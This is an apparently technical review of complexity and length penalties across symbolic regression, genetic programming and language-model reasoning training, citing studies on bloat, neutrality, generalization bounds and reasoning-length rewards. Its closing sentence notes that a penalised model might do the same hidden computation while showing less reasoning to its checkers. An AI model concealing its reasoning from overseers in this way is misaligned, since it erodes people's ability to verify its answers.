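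The best weight varied with the task. Among the datasets with no known formula, weights of 0.5 or 1 worked best for those with three input variables, and 0 or 0.1 for those with eight or nine. On the generated functions, Shojaee and colleagues also tested inputs outside the range used for fitting. The unpenalised formulas fitted best within that range but relatively poorly once the inputs were spread more than eight times as widely.

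TPSR applies its penalty during the search, so these results mix two of the three losses. The language could express the accurate formulas, since the search found them at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$ the search may have found and rejected them, or it may never have generated them. Computing the $\lambda = 1$ reward for the formulas found at $\lambda = 0$ would settle the question.

Rao and colleagues fixed the set of candidate models first to isolate the effect of choosing among them. Their selection rule finds the smallest error among the saved models, keeps every model whose error is at most $\alpha$ times that error, and returns the simplest one. A larger $\alpha$ therefore allows a worse fit in exchange for a simpler model.

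| $\alpha$, KineSelect candidates | Reaction score | $R^2$ from a new starting point | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.323 | 0.598 | 125 |
| 20 | 0.417 | 0.527 | 61 |

Accepting a much larger error brought the chosen reactions closer to the true ones but made the predictions worse. Values of $\alpha$ above 20 simplified the models further without improving the reaction score. With SISR's candidates, the reaction score peaked at an $\alpha$ of about 2 to 5, then generally fell as the models lost necessary reactions. The right penalty strength therefore depended on the candidates and the model's purpose, even within one benchmark.

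Often, a mechanism shorter than the true one also fitted. In one system with three quantities, the first changes according to $\dot x_0 = k_1x_0 - k_2x_0x_2$. KineSelect returned $\dot x_0 = -k_4x_0x_2$. This model omits the growth term but still predicted the system from a new starting point with an $R^2$ of 1.000. KineSelect's language allows such a term, since the polynomial it returned for the cell cycle contains one. The published result does not show whether the selection rule rejected the complete model or the search never produced it.

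Size alone did not identify the right model either. Rao and colleagues' preferred selection rule multiplies a score for fit by a score for simplicity. It chose models averaging 62 nodes, almost the same as with $\alpha = 20$, but their reaction score was higher, at 0.447 against 0.417.

### Searches that never reach the right model

Elaborate solutions are hard to find even without a penalty. *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) studies circuits of logic gates and finds that few of the possible circuits produce complex behaviours, and that mutations easily break those that do. A size penalty makes the search harder still whenever a new part brings no benefit until another is added, as in the MAJORITY variant that a search with lexicographic pressure failed to solve.

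In the extreme case, a whole population shrinks to programs too small to do anything. This can happen even under Pareto selection, which has no penalty weight to set too high. In *Multi-Objective Methods for Tree Size Control* (2003), de Jong and Pollack concluded that the method needs explicit measures to maintain diversity. Without them, and with crossover as the only way to vary programs, their populations had rapidly collapsed to single-node trees. De Jong, Watson and Pollack had added diversity as a third goal beside fit and size in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods* (2001). Their search solved parity problems, in which a program must report whether the number of 1s among its inputs is even, and found what they believed to be the smallest solutions for three, four and five inputs.

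Crossover keeps producing single-node trees, which often become parents because no tree is smaller. Two single-node parents can produce only single-node offspring. The search can reduce size immediately by choosing small parents, but improving the fit requires a lucky discovery.

Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, dispute the remedy. They noticed that de Jong and Pollack had introduced mutation and diversity measures at the same time, so either could have prevented the collapse. They separated the two effects in tests on six-input parity and four classification problems. With crossover alone, populations of 100 trees always collapsed, in one setup within about ten generations. Mutating every offspring prevented this in all eight combinations of methods they tried, without any explicit diversity measure.

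Further tests showed why mutation worked. The only node in a one-node tree is its root, so mutation always replaces it with something new. Mutating only at the root was enough to prevent collapse, but mutating everywhere except the root was not. With mutation applied to only 25%, 50% or 75% of the offspring, the population still partly collapsed. Setting a minimum tree depth did not help, because without mutation the whole population shrank to exactly that depth. A minimum depth does not provide the steady supply of larger trees needed to counter the pressure towards small ones.

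A few collapsed runs can distort comparisons between methods. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that parsimony pressure often produced poor average results because a few failed populations outweighed the successful ones. Suppose that eight of ten penalised runs score 0.95 and the other two collapse to 0.10, while ten unpenalised runs all score 0.85. The penalised runs average only 0.78, although eight of them beat every unpenalised run. A user who can run the search several times and keep the best result would choose the penalty. Soule and Foster also found that the relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicates whether it will fail, so a designer could monitor that relationship during the run.

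### Does inactive code help later improvement?

A penalty on size may also remove code that is useless now but would have become useful later. Researchers have debated this mainly in Cartesian genetic programming, which describes a program as a fixed number of gates and the connections between them. Only gates that lead to the output affect the program's behaviour. A mutation can alter an unconnected gate without changing the score, and a later mutation can connect it.

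Suppose an improvement needs two particular changes, each with a chance of one in 1,000 per step, and neither helps alone. Making both in the same step would take about a million steps on average. If the search can make the first change in unconnected gates and keep it, it needs only about 2,000. In practice it needs more, because further mutations may destroy the first change before the search can use it.

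Yu and Miller (2002), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality*, tested neutral changes, which leave the score unchanged, on problems where nearly every wrong program scores the same and the score therefore gives the search little guidance. Allowing neutral changes raised the success rate in most cases on four problems. Miller and Smith (2006), in *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming*, found that searches improved most readily with very long descriptions in which more than 95% of the genes were inactive. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, describe neutral change as a strong aid in escaping local optima, which are candidates that no small change improves.

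Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, reached the opposite conclusion on a simplified parity problem. If one formula in 10,000 solves a problem, drawing formulas at random should take about 10,000 attempts on average to find a solution. Collins found that Cartesian genetic programming did significantly worse than random drawing would be expected to, because the representation that makes neutral changes possible also biased which formulas it tried.

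These results are compatible because Yu and Miller compared searches with and without neutral changes in one representation, while Collins compared that representation with the formulas themselves. Neutral changes can help a search whose representation is poorly suited to the problem. Parity is also an unusual test, because changing any single input reverses the right answer.

Evidence from Cartesian programs does not automatically apply to growing trees. A Cartesian program has a fixed number of gates, so inactive gates cannot multiply without limit. For trees, *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* points out that code which protects a program from damage also makes it harder to improve. But the paper considers that such code might help too, noting that some DNA once dismissed as junk turned out to control when genes are active.

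A designer can avoid much of the dispute by penalising only the parts of a program that affect its output, while limiting the program's total size. The search then keeps some spare code, which the user can delete to get a small result. This would not help when the intermediate parts do affect the output, because the penalty would count them.

### Do simpler models really predict better?

In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos challenged the assumption made so far, that simplicity improves prediction until the penalty becomes too strong. He separated two claims that people often merge. He largely accepted the first, that when two models predict new data equally well, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is valuable in itself. He rejected the second, that when two models have the same error on the scoring data, the simpler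 will probably predict better.

The mathematical case for the rejected claim often rests on a result about sets of models. Suppose a designer fixes a set of $N$ models before seeing the data, and one of them classifies all $n$ examples correctly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples is at most

$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 models, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 1%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the models, so a set of 1,000 enormous formulas gets the same guarantee as a set of 1,000 tiny ones. On this view, overfitting comes from trying many models, and large models are risky mainly because there are so many of them to try.

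Domingos also cited experimental evidence that combining many models into one larger model often gives better predictions than any single member. Geoffrey Webb had added branches to decision trees without changing their errors on the training data, and the larger trees tended to predict better.

A neural network can classify new images well even when its number of parameters suggests that it will overfit severely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers, including one with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters for 50,000 training images. It could fit those images perfectly even when the researchers replaced every label with a random one, so it had the capacity to memorise. Trained on the true labels without any explicit penalty on complexity, it again fitted them perfectly, yet it classified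 about 86% of new images correctly.

Andrew Gordon Wilson replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that such networks can be simple in another sense. A network may be able to represent very complicated functions and still learn one with a short description. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, which keeps every function available but favours simpler ones when the data allow. Similarly, a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term can fit a complicated curve when necessary but otherwise stays smooth.

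Wilson relies on guarantees that replace the number of models with description length. For a model that takes $K$ bits to describe in a code fixed in advance, the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta$. Storing 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each takes 51 million bits, which with 50,000 images gives a limit of about 19. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. If someone could compress the trained network to 8,000 bits, the limit would be 0.24.

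This also answers part of Domingos's objection. Only 2,047 codes have ten bits or fewer, so the models they describe form a small set. Choosing a model with a short code therefore protects against overfitting, provided the designer fixed the coding scheme beforehand. But a scheme can assign a short code to a huge formula, which then gets the same protection. This protection does not justify penalising nodes, lines or parameters unless models with fewer of them are also the ones likely to be right.

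The guarantee is only an upper limit, and a network may predict well for reasons that the limit does not account for. A count of components can be a good penalty when the aim is a readable result, but if the aim is prediction, the designer of a model search should check on new data whether that particular count helps.

### Paying language models to reason briefly

Developers now apply length penalties on a much larger scale, to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make this reasoning longer, and users pay for every token. Much of the extra text is repeated checks, but on a hard problem another check may reveal the mistake.

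Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes an early example of a length penalty. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Among correct answers, the length reward falls from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can lose points for being long but get no bonus for being short. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow early training, so it first trained the model without the penalty and added it later. The model has to find a successful line of reasoning before it can learn to shorten it, which is the same difficulty as in searches that cannot reach a good large program.

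Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette (2025) used a related reward in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. A correct answer gets a smaller reward if it is long compared with other correct answers to the same problem, and a wrong answer gets none. Correct answers to hard problems are therefore not penalised for needing more reasoning than easy ones. Training two openly available models with this reward shortened their reasoning considerably and preserved most of their accuracy.

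A fixed penalty per token is riskier. The next table uses invented accuracies for an easy and a hard problem, with penalties of 0.02 and 0.15 per 1,000 tokens. The last column multiplies the larger penalty by the share of attempts that currently succeed, assumed to be 0.99 for the easy problem and 0.5 for the hard one.

| Problem and length | Accuracy | Reward, low price | Reward, high price | Reward, adjusted price |
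|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Easy, 4,000 tokens | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Hard, 1,000 tokens | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Hard, 4,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

With the low penalty, the model does best by answering the easy problem briefly and the hard one at length. With the high penalty, it does best by answering both briefly, and its accuracy on the hard problem falls from 50% to 20%. With the adjusted penalty, it again does best by answering the hard problem at length.

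Violet Xiang, Chase Blagden and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive penalty of this kind in *Just Enough Thinking*. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the penalty per token rises with the share of correct attempts. The method halved the average number of tokens used by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without a significant drop in performance. The resulting model used fewer tokens on easy problems and more on difficult ones than models trained with fixed budgets or a uniform penalty, and it was more accurate on the hardest problems.

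A low success rate can mean that a problem needs more reasoning, or that the model cannot solve it at any length. In the second case, the adjustment's low penalty lets the model generate tokens that achieve nothing. The token savings may not carry over to other tasks or larger models, because the experiments used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

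Accuracy therefore holds when the penalty mostly removes repetition, and falls when the penalty on further reasoning outweighs what that reasoning adds to the chance of success. Code can get worse in the same way, as it did in *SlopCodeBench* when the prompt warned agents against verbosity.

Token counts measure only one kind of complexity. A 200-token solution might contain ten steps that any reader can follow or one leap that only an expert could check, and both would receive the same penalty. A language model also does part of its computation without writing it down, so shorter reasoning may mean that it is doing less unnecessary work, or that it is doing the same work and showing less of it to the people who check its answers.
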